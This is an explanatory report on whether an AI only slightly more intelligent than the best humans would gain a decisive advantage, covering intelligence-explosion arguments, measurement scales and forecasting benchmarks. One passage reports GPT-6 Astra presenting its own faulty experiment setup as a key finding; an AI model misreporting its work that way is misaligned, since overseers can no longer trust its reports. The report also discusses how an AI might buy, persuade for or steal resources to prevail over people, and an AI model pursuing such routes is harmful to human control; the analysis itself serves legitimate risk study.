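# Whether an AI a few per cent more intelligent than humans would have a decisive advantage over them

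## The argument that a slightly more intelligent system gains only a slight advantage

Much of the writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns a machine that thinks better than any human, often without specifying how much better. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that is 5 per cent better at thinking than the best people in every field. Given the same facts, it picks slightly better chess moves and slightly more promising drug molecules. If the system and the people come to want incompatible things, should the people expect to lose?

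Many writers treat being outthought as dangerous in itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he recalls that the gorilla's ancestors gave rise to the human lineage and asks how gorillas feel about it now. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, concluded that humanity's destiny is now mostly outside its control. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is more exact in *The Adolescence of Technology* about the level of AI that worries him. His definition begins with a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has other parts, but the intelligence it requires is only just above that of the best people.

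The opposing view is that a small gain in intelligence produces a small gain in results, and that people who hold most of the world's resources do not lose them to an opponent slightly better at everything.

### Intelligence, capability and power

Both sides use the word "intelligence" loosely, and some of the disagreement disappears once its different meanings are separated. Here, intelligence means the ability to find good answers and plans from given information, across many kinds of task. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a similar notion as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is not "cross-domain" because it could only play chess.

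Capability is what a system can get done at a task with the tools, data and time it has. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance, and it depends on resources and position as well as capability. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to prevail over all opposition, which is much more than doing better on average. Returns to intelligence are the extra results from a given increase in intelligence, with other things held fixed.

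If a shipping firm replaces its route planner with a more intelligent one, the new planner finds better routes from the same orders and charts. It would also find better schedules for a hospital or a mine. If the firm then adds live weather data, its fuel bill falls again because the planner has become more capable, though it reasons no better and so is no more intelligent. The firm's power is its ability to take customers from rivals who fight back, which depends on its ships, credit and contracts with ports. The return to intelligence is the fuel that a better planner saves with the fleet and the data unchanged. The firm would have a decisive advantage only if it could beat all its rivals acting together, which is far more than earning a little more than they do in most years.

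In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the relevant property is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They note that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, contains the fullest statement of why a somewhat smarter system need not overpower people. Grace makes a similar point by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can have drinks brought from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from discoveries that other people made and shared, and from a society that lets him buy some of what those discoveries produced.

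Although Amodei worries about AI, he has urged people to think in terms of returns to intelligence. In an October 2024 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compared intelligence to the pilots of an air force, since hiring more of them does little once the planes run out. The economist Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI with the same essay's question of how much being smarter helps with a task, and on what timescale. A person can therefore fear very capable AI and still believe that returns to intelligence diminish. The dispute is over how much they diminish and where.

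### From Good's machine to Naam's objection

The claim that superior intelligence leads to an overwhelming advantage goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. According to Gizmodo, the paper begins by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good did not intend it purely as a warning.

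Good's definition assumes a large initial gap. A system 5 per cent better than the best people does not far surpass anyone, so his argument applies to it only if it can build a successor better than itself by a similar margin, and the successor can do the same. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument and calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

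Yudkowsky recast the thesis as a question about rates of return, and explained it with the first nuclear pile, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the Chicago pile *k* reached 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky used the pile as an illustration and said it was not evidence about minds, but he took from it the names for three outcomes when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. In a "fizzle", each round of improvement yields much less than the one before. In "combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth. In an "explosion", the first system to achieve sustainable returns improves itself vastly and quickly.

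Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, argued for something close to the fizzle in February 2014, in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI raises itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, he rejects that scenario "because most real-world problems don't scale linearly". A problem scales linearly when doubling its size doubles the work. Naam gives computational chemistry as an example of a problem that doesn't. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists do not attempt the exact equations for systems of more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and crudest approximations take four times the work for twice the size. Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing minds grows in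 a similar way, each generation of AI improves on its predecessor by less, and progress levels off.

Another of Naam's objections does not depend on computation. He wrote that entities with far more than human intelligence already exist in the form of corporations. Intel applies the brainpower of tens of thousands of employees, and probably millions of processor cores, to designing better processors, which then help to design the next ones. The result was progress at a roughly constant pace. Naam suggested that a machine smarter than one person would not come close to matching Intel's tens of thousands of employees, and might get good job offers from such organisations. He had held a version of this view since at least 2010, when he described groups of people working with software as greater-than-human intelligences in a passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*.

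Hertling (2014) replied to Naam the same month in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*. He agreed that there would be no hard takeoff and added a reason of his own. An AI testing 1,000 ideas for improving itself, at 12 hours of training and testing each, would need 1.4 years for a single round. But he thought Naam had left out copying and speed. There are perhaps a few thousand very strong human chess players, while the best chess program can run on millions of machines. Hertling expected that, as hardware became cheaper, general AI could also run on millions of machines within twenty years of the first one.

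The writer Gwern Branwen then did Naam's objection the service of writing it out in full, in order to attack it. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets it out as eight numbered premises, the later ones being consequences of the earlier:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to computationally difficult classes.
2. An agent can solve a task of this kind only when the problem is small.
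3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents do.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
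8. So the arrival of intelligent AI agents will have only small consequences in total.

Gwern accepts that the reasoning is valid, but holds that it depends on all of premises 1 to 5 and that each is questionable or false. He objects to the first, for instance, because the theorems about difficulty concern exact answers in the worst case, and most users are content with less. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is a textbook example of an intractable problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. He argues against the fourth and fifth premises that tiny margins win races and that small advantages accumulate.

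Naam had written about how fast an AI could improve itself. Gwern's fourth and fifth premises concern a broader question, how much a better answer is worth once somebody has it, and a sceptic can defend them without any theory of computation. Later sceptics have argued on several other grounds. The philosopher David Thorstad stayed closest to Naam but argued from the historical record. According to the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a circuit has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, yet nobody thinks computers are 33 million times more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal instead to irreducible error, which remains however well one reasons, because the outcome is partly random or the data are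 missing.

In 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet made the strongest version of the claim. He said that intelligence has an upper bound, and that improving it further is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Smith, who had written in February that humanity's destiny was out of its hands, took the idea seriously a few months later on his blog Noahpinion. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, but people were still going to work and getting paid much as before. Smith said only that such a bound was possible. He also thought AI could transform the economy without being much smarter than a person, partly because people can make as many copies as their data centres can run.

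### The five premises

Without the complexity theory, the argument for a slight advantage comes to this:

1. "A few per cent more intelligent" has a definite meaning. There is some quantity of which the system has 5 per cent more than the best people, and some way to measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are otherwise close allies of the argument, doubt this one: they do not think that intelligence lies on a single scale.

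2. The system does only slightly better at each task. A little more intelligence does not turn failure into success across whole classes of problems. Grace gives one possible reason, which is that some tasks leave little room above human performance. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses.

3. Slightly better results add up to only slightly more over time. This premise denies that compounding, in which each success builds on or multiplies the last, turns a small edge into a large one. It is the successor to Gwern's fifth.

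4. The gap stays small long enough for people to respond. A response might mean restricting the system, or giving people better tools of their own. The premise covers successors as well as the system itself, so this is where Good's explosion and Naam's reply to it belong.

5. Intelligence does not supply the matter, energy, experiments and time that results require. Amodei's missing planes are an example, and economists have modelled the general case, as in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, where returns to intelligence saturate because physical inputs do not keep pace.

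The conclusion is that the system has no decisive advantage.

### What the conclusion needs

Together, premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that a lead that is small on every task stays small in total and does not widen before people can act. The conclusion also requires an assumption that usually goes unstated, which is that people begin with resources and a position at least as good as the system's. If the two sides were otherwise equal, a slight advantage might be decisive.

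If premise 1 fails because nobody can say what 5 per cent more intelligence would be, the conclusion becomes unclear, though not false. A defender could define a slightly more intelligent system as one that does slightly better at each task. Premise 2 would then be true by definition, and the argument would depend entirely on premise 3.

Premise 5 can partly support the conclusion on its own. A system cannot carry out even very good plans without the inputs they require, and it will not prevail if people control those inputs and can refuse them. But this needs a stronger claim than premise 5 makes, because a system whose intelligence does not create electricity or laboratory time might still buy them, persuade someone to provide them, or steal them. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario includes an AI that buys or steals access to computers. Hertling and Smith are right that software can multiply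 in a way people cannot, but each running copy also needs hardware that somebody owns.

If only premise 2 is false, the system has a large lead at some tasks, and the danger depends on which ones, since a large lead in proving theorems threatens people less than a large lead in breaking into their computers. If only premise 3 is false, an advantage that looks harmless in any one contest grows with repetition, and people are safe only if they can interrupt the repetition or if scarce inputs limit it. If only premise 4 is false, the argument is still correct about the system that is 5 per cent better, but a system that is 50 per cent better would soon replace it, and the argument does not apply to that one. If only premise 5 is false, the other premises still support the conclusion, but it no longer has a fallback.

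Gwern wrote that any one of his objections, if true, destroys the argument. That is fair if the argument needs every premise. But premise 5 partly supports the conclusion on its own, so one successful objection may do less damage, and even a fatal one would leave the conclusion unproved rather than refuted. Anyone who thinks a slight lead is decisive still has to explain how better plans would let the system prevail over everyone else.

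## What "a few per cent more intelligent" can mean

The argument's first premise is that a system can be 5 per cent more intelligent than the most intelligent people. Whether that figure means anything depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

The simplest scales are ordinal and give only an order. A runner who comes second may have lost by a step or by a minute, and the placings are the same. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so a day that warms from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius warms by as much as one that goes from 20 to 25. A ratio scale also has a true zero, where there is none of the thing. Length, weight and money are measured on ratio scales.

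A percentage increase makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. When a room warms from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius, the Celsius reading rises by 5 per cent. The Fahrenheit reading goes from 68 to 69.8, a rise of 2.6 per cent. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the rise is about a third of 1 per cent. Only the Kelvin figure compares two real amounts, because the other two scales put zero at an arbitrary point.

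### IQ

An IQ score begins as a ranking. In the classical method, testers rank the people who took a test, work out what share of them each person beat, and convert that share to a value on a bell curve. By convention, they then set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. They could have chosen 0 and 1 instead. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a person who now scores 145 would then score 3 against an average of 0, and so be "infinitely" smarter than average.

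So 10 per cent more IQ has no fixed meaning. Going from 100 to 110 takes a person from the middle of the population to about the top quarter, while going from 130 to 143 takes them from the top one in 44 to about the top one in 480. The ranking doesn't show which of these is the larger gain in intelligence, or whether either is a gain of a tenth.

IQ is even less useful for measuring a machine that outperforms everyone. IQ scoring uses a bell curve to convert people's ranks into numbers, and with about eight billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of roughly 195. A machine that outperforms all of them is outside this ranking, so IQ cannot measure how far ahead it is. IQ still predicts school results and job performance fairly well, as Lewis accepts, but this only requires it to rank people in roughly the right order.

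### Chess ratings

The Elo rating, which chess players use, has a firmer meaning because differences in it predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose a player rated 3,000 improves by 3 per cent, which is 90 points. Then 10^(−90/400) is about 0.60, and the expected score against the player's former self is 1/1.60, or about 63 per cent. Suppose the chess authorities then subtract 1,000 from every rating. The same improvement now takes the player from 2,000 to 2,090, which is 4.5 per cent. The formula still predicts 63 per cent, because it uses only the difference between ratings, and the player is no stronger or weaker than before. The same percentage improvement also brings a smaller advantage at lower ratings. For a player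 rated 1,000, 3 per cent is 30 points, which gives an expected score of only 54 per cent.

Elo ratings can, however, be converted to a ratio scale. Raising 10 to the power of a player's rating divided by 400 gives the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that the first beats the second. A player with zero strength would always lose to everyone. As Lewis explains, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Subtracting 1,000 from all ratings divides every strength by the same number, so their ratios stay the same.

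On this scale, the premise has a definite meaning, and the advantage it describes is slight. The player who gained 90 points became 68 per cent stronger. A player who is 5 per cent stronger than another leads by about 8 points and has an expected score of 51.2 per cent.

This meaning does not carry over to work in general. If one AI model beats another in 99.9 per cent of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but Lewis denies that this makes it 1,000 times better at programming. It might have written only slightly better code each time. Odds of winning measure how reliably one side beats the other, which is nearly all anyone means by playing chess well, but in most work people also care how good the result is.

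### Accuracy and prediction loss

Much of the evidence about AI comes as accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Accuracy has a true zero, so percentage changes in it are meaningful, but the same improvement can be expressed as several different percentages. A system that goes from 98 to 99 per cent has raised its accuracy by 1 per cent, halved its errors, and roughly doubled its odds of being right, from 49:1 to 99:1. A system that goes from 1 to 2 per cent has doubled its correct answers but cut its errors by only 1 per cent.

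Whether halving the errors or doubling the successes matters more depends on how the answers will be used. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a per cent may be all that counts, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero might transform a field. Doubling the successes matters more in the search for a new antibiotic, where failures can be tolerated, whereas halving the errors matters more for an autopilot. This is especially so because a flight takes many steps and one mistake can spoil the rest.

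Prediction loss, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, has the same trouble. At each point in a text the model gives a probability to every fragment of a word that might come next. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that did come, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Suppose a new version lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9. Here are some ways to state that improvement:

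- The loss has fallen by 5 per cent.
- The typical probability given to the right fragment has risen from 13.5 to 15 per cent, which is a rise of about a tenth.
- Over a passage of 1,000 fragments these gains multiply, and the new version gives the whole passage a probability more than 10^43 times as high.
- Some of the loss is irreducible error, since nobody can know what name a novelist will pick for a character. If 1.7 of the original 2.0 was of that kind, the new version has removed a third of the error that anything could remove.

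None of these shows how much more intelligent the new version is. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which correlates weakly with intelligence and, like loss, has a true zero. Yet a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

### One upgrade on several scales

The same AI model can have very different scores on different scales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles Elo, with the benchmarks as opponents. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model's expected score depends on how far its capability exceeds that difficulty. Like Elo, the index has no maximum and no true zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7 before a change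 of scale.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks involve software. The table compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude, released in November 2025 and February 2026, using index scores from Epoch AI and task lengths that Lewis quotes from METR.

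| Scale | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 150.0 | 155.0 | 3.3% |
| Epoch's index with 100 subtracted from every score | 50.0 | 55.0 | 10% |
| Length of task completed half the time | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 145% |

If METR requires success 80 per cent of the time instead of half, the rise in the last row shrinks to about 40 per cent. The same upgrade could therefore be called slight or enormous, depending on which reputable figure a reader cites.

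Lewis argues that measuring task length in minutes exaggerates gains in capability. If minutes measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for that person, so steady gains in ability appear as repeated doublings in minutes. The logarithm of task length would then be the better scale, and it agrees fairly well with Epoch's index. Minutes still have some merit as a measure, since employers pay by the hour, and Lewis allows that a system able to do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful.

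He also disputes Epoch's claim that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the index. He says the gains come out equal because Epoch assumes a particular S-shaped curve linking capability to benchmark scores, and other curves fit the data as well. This dispute is about whether the index is an interval scale. Nobody claims that it is a ratio scale, which percentages require, and Epoch AI calls the absolute values meaningless on their own. A 3 per cent increase on the index is therefore no more meaningful than a 3 per cent increase in degrees Celsius.

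A single number can also hide which model is better at a particular task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 166 on the index against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch counted only software engineering, the order reversed, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. With gaps this small, the ranking depends on how much weight one chooses to give mathematics relative to programming. The strengths and weaknesses of people and machines differ much more than those of these two models. Lewis imagines a bat scientist judging that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

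### The same two models at work

AI models with similar scores on an index can differ widely in how well they do a job. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how they did on tasks from Epoch's own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, though none of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

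Each average is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that the model met. Astra missed about 35 per cent of them and Fable about 18 per cent, so Astra failed nearly twice as often. Neither model completed any task to the standard of an employee. The size of the gap between the models therefore depends on the scale used.

An average of 65 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained in *We tried to automate Epoch* after an earlier round in October. The requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, and the last few can matter more than all the others to an employer deciding whether to hand over a task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Every task would have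 gone back for revision if a person had handed it in. Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The 17 points are a rough figure. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two of them can change the average a lot. The previous versions of the two models tied at 65 per cent in that round.

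### Chollet's ball

François Chollet's image of the ball and the tower, from March 2026, would give the premise a proper scale. He described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". It converts experience into the ability to deal with new situations, so the more intelligent of two learners needs less experience to gain the same ability. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a critical essay on Chollet's posts, Towell identifies the upper bound with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours the simpler ones. No real machine can carry it out in full.

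A ratio of this kind has a true zero, so "5 per cent more intelligent" would have a definite meaning. It also has a maximum, which would limit the machine's lead. If the best people stood at 90 per cent of the maximum, no machine could exceed them by more than about 11 per cent, so any advantage in intelligence would be slight.

Nobody has measured how close people are to the mathematical limit, however. Towell mentions in Chollet's favour that people score around 85 per cent on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from very few examples, but a score on one set of puzzles does not measure that distance. Even a lead known to be small would raise the problem with accuracy again. A ball that goes from 98 to 99 per cent round has half as many flaws, and how much that matters depends on what the ball is for.

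Towell first objects that there is no single best shape. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best on all possible problems. Human thinking suits the problems our ancestors faced and may be poor at others. But the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to find, so it does not show that people are bad at any problem in the actual world.

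Towell's example of protein folding is better evidence. Chollet granted that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but said that people can mostly get these from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables without helping anyone think about more than about seven of them at once. The shape of a protein depends on thousands of parts that all affect one another. People with supercomputers tried for decades to predict it before AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, succeeded. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built and now use. That answer is fair as long as people have access to the best tools, including any the machines have.

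Chollet's bound is harder to apply to speed and the number of copies. Nothing suggests that either has a limit near the human level, and each can matter more than a better answer. Lewis remarks that a reply from GPT-4 in a second is generally worth far more than one from GPT-5 in a year. As this report uses the terms, speed, memory and copies add to capability but not to intelligence. So a system could be 5 per cent ahead of the best people on Chollet's ratio and much further ahead at a job, if it worked a hundred times faster or ran as ten thousand copies. Someone who argues from a slight lead in intelligence has to say whether the system also has these other leads.

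### A version of the premise that works

The premise fails as first stated because percentages have no meaning on any known scale of general intelligence. Naming the task, the scale and the size of the gap would fix it. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking a score's units before using it, and tracking concrete milestones separately rather than combining them into one number. Lewis likewise advises arguing about specific questions in their own units. For AI's danger to computer security, those might be the number of incidents or the price of insurance.

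A system can be 5 per cent better than the best humans on one scale without being 5 per cent better on another. It might miss 19 tumours where the best radiologists, given the same scans, miss 20. It might complete a legal search in 57 minutes when the best lawyers take an hour. Or it might be 5 per cent stronger than the best human player at a game, in which case its expected score against that player would be 51.2 per cent.

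Where no such scale exists, people can often still compare gaps. Lewis notes that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is plainly much larger. A defender of the argument could similarly call a system slightly better than the best surgeons if its lead over them is much smaller than their lead over ordinary surgeons. This comparison needs no percentage or single scale of intelligence, so it also answers Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that such a scale exists.

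The repaired premise claims less than the original, because it describes a lead on only one task at a time. Even a small reduction in errors per scan may greatly reduce the number of lawsuits or deaths. Nobody can call a lead in a conflict slight without first stating how much it changes the chance of winning.

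## Tasks that leave little room for better thinking

The second premise is that a slightly more intelligent system does only slightly better at each task. This is easiest to defend for tasks that people already do almost as well as possible. For a few games, we know exactly what the result of perfect play is.

### Games, draws and luck

Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a child can learn the right move in every position that matters. A far more intelligent machine could only draw against a child who has learned these moves. It might beat careless opponents more often than the child does by setting more traps, but only because those opponents make mistakes. Draughts has about 500 billion billion positions, yet in 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides also ends in a draw. The team's program cannot lose, however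 intelligent its opponent.

Nobody has solved chess, but the strongest programs draw with each other most of the time. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155 games against the program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero was clearly stronger, since it won about 26 games for each one it lost. But it scored only 57 per cent, counting each draw as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Organisers of computer tournaments now make the programs start from lopsided openings, because otherwise too many games would end in draws.

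Chess still doesn't support the premise. The best human players lose to these programs almost every time, so there was plenty of room to improve on human play. For the premise to hold for a task, the best people, and not just the best machines, must already be close to the limit of how well it can be done.

In poker, luck can make a large difference in skill look small. In January 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the forced bet that sets the stakes). If luck typically moves the result of a single hand by 15 big blinds, it moves the total over a hundred hands by about 150, ten times Libratus's edge. Libratus would then finish ahead only 54 per cent of the time over a hundred hands, but more than 99.9 per cent of the time over the whole match. Winning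 only slightly more than half of short contests is therefore weak evidence that a task has little room for skill.

### What no forecaster can remove

Forecasting world events also involves luck, and human forecasters may be close to the best possible performance. Forecasting matters more than any game, because anyone who plans an investment or a war has to guess what other people will do.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0.

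Now suppose that an event's chance is *p*, given everything a forecaster could know at the time, and that the forecaster says *f*. The average score over many such events is

average Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which even an ideal forecaster would incur. For events with an 80 per cent chance, it is 0.16. Better thinking can shrink only the second term, which is already small. A forecaster who says 70 per cent when the true chance is 80 adds just 0.01 to the error.

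This is why forecasters of very different skill get similar scores. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that on ForecastBench, a continually updated test of forecasting, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.096 and the general public scored about 0.121. If the superforecasters had known the true chance of every event, even this small gap of 0.025 would mean the public's probabilities were typically off by 16 percentage points. But nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.096 is irreducible.

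One source of irreducible error is chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster with the old measurements would gain nothing if the old forecaster was already using the right equations. Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that not even a god could predict the exact weather in one cubic metre of air three weeks ahead.

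Politics is also hard to predict because people respond to forecasts and to each other. Governments adjust to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining, as Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* puts it. The article concludes that social and political prediction will stay less accurate than weather forecasting. That may well be true, but the best human forecasters could still be close to the limit of possible accuracy or far from it.

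### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor think humans are already very close to the best possible performance on some tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident of this when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

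The essay acknowledges that its prediction needs careful wording to be precise. People have well-known minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration, meaning that events they call 70 per cent likely happen more or less often than that. An AI could gain a small advantage by avoiding such errors, and the essay does not settle how large an advantage would count as meaningful.

Trained human forecasters used to be comfortably ahead of AI. In 2023, according to a study described in *Foresight Arena*, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, later measured superforecasters' lead over the best AI at 0.017 Brier points. Its paper *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates that lead with about a year of AI progress and extrapolates to parity in November 2026, with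 a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

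### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that all the human forecasts came from one round in July 2024, whereas the AI systems kept improving and answered later questions. To compare the two, the institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of the questions, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, with little chance to update their answers, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, which the company published in April, notes that each question had drawn about eight forecasters on average, while even the company's most basic commissions use 16 or more.

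These objections have force because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. A company that sells human forecasts has an interest in raising such objections, but the institute concedes the point about the date.

The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the prices provided in *The Copier Line* and found that 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none demonstrably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so near-equality on these questions partly reflects a shared starting point.

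*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, likewise did not treat such results as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster. The institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would solve the problem of the old baseline, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers the same new questions as a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which both teams were scored on the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so that the bots could not copy them.

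When an event happens, the bots' score on that question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better. For each average, the last column of the table shows the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 50 per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the whole series.

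| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That figure implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots may actually have been ahead. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

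In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus's Pros as beating AI "by a large margin", but the 2026 results have made that claim out of date. The company also complained that the contest's questions are all short-term, which is still true. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Results on such questions are little guide to forecasting wars or elections several years away, where good data are scarce.

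Results from open tournaments are similar. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. He reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and that bots held five of the top ten places. He compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and does not treat them as a strict test.

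### What parity says about the ceiling

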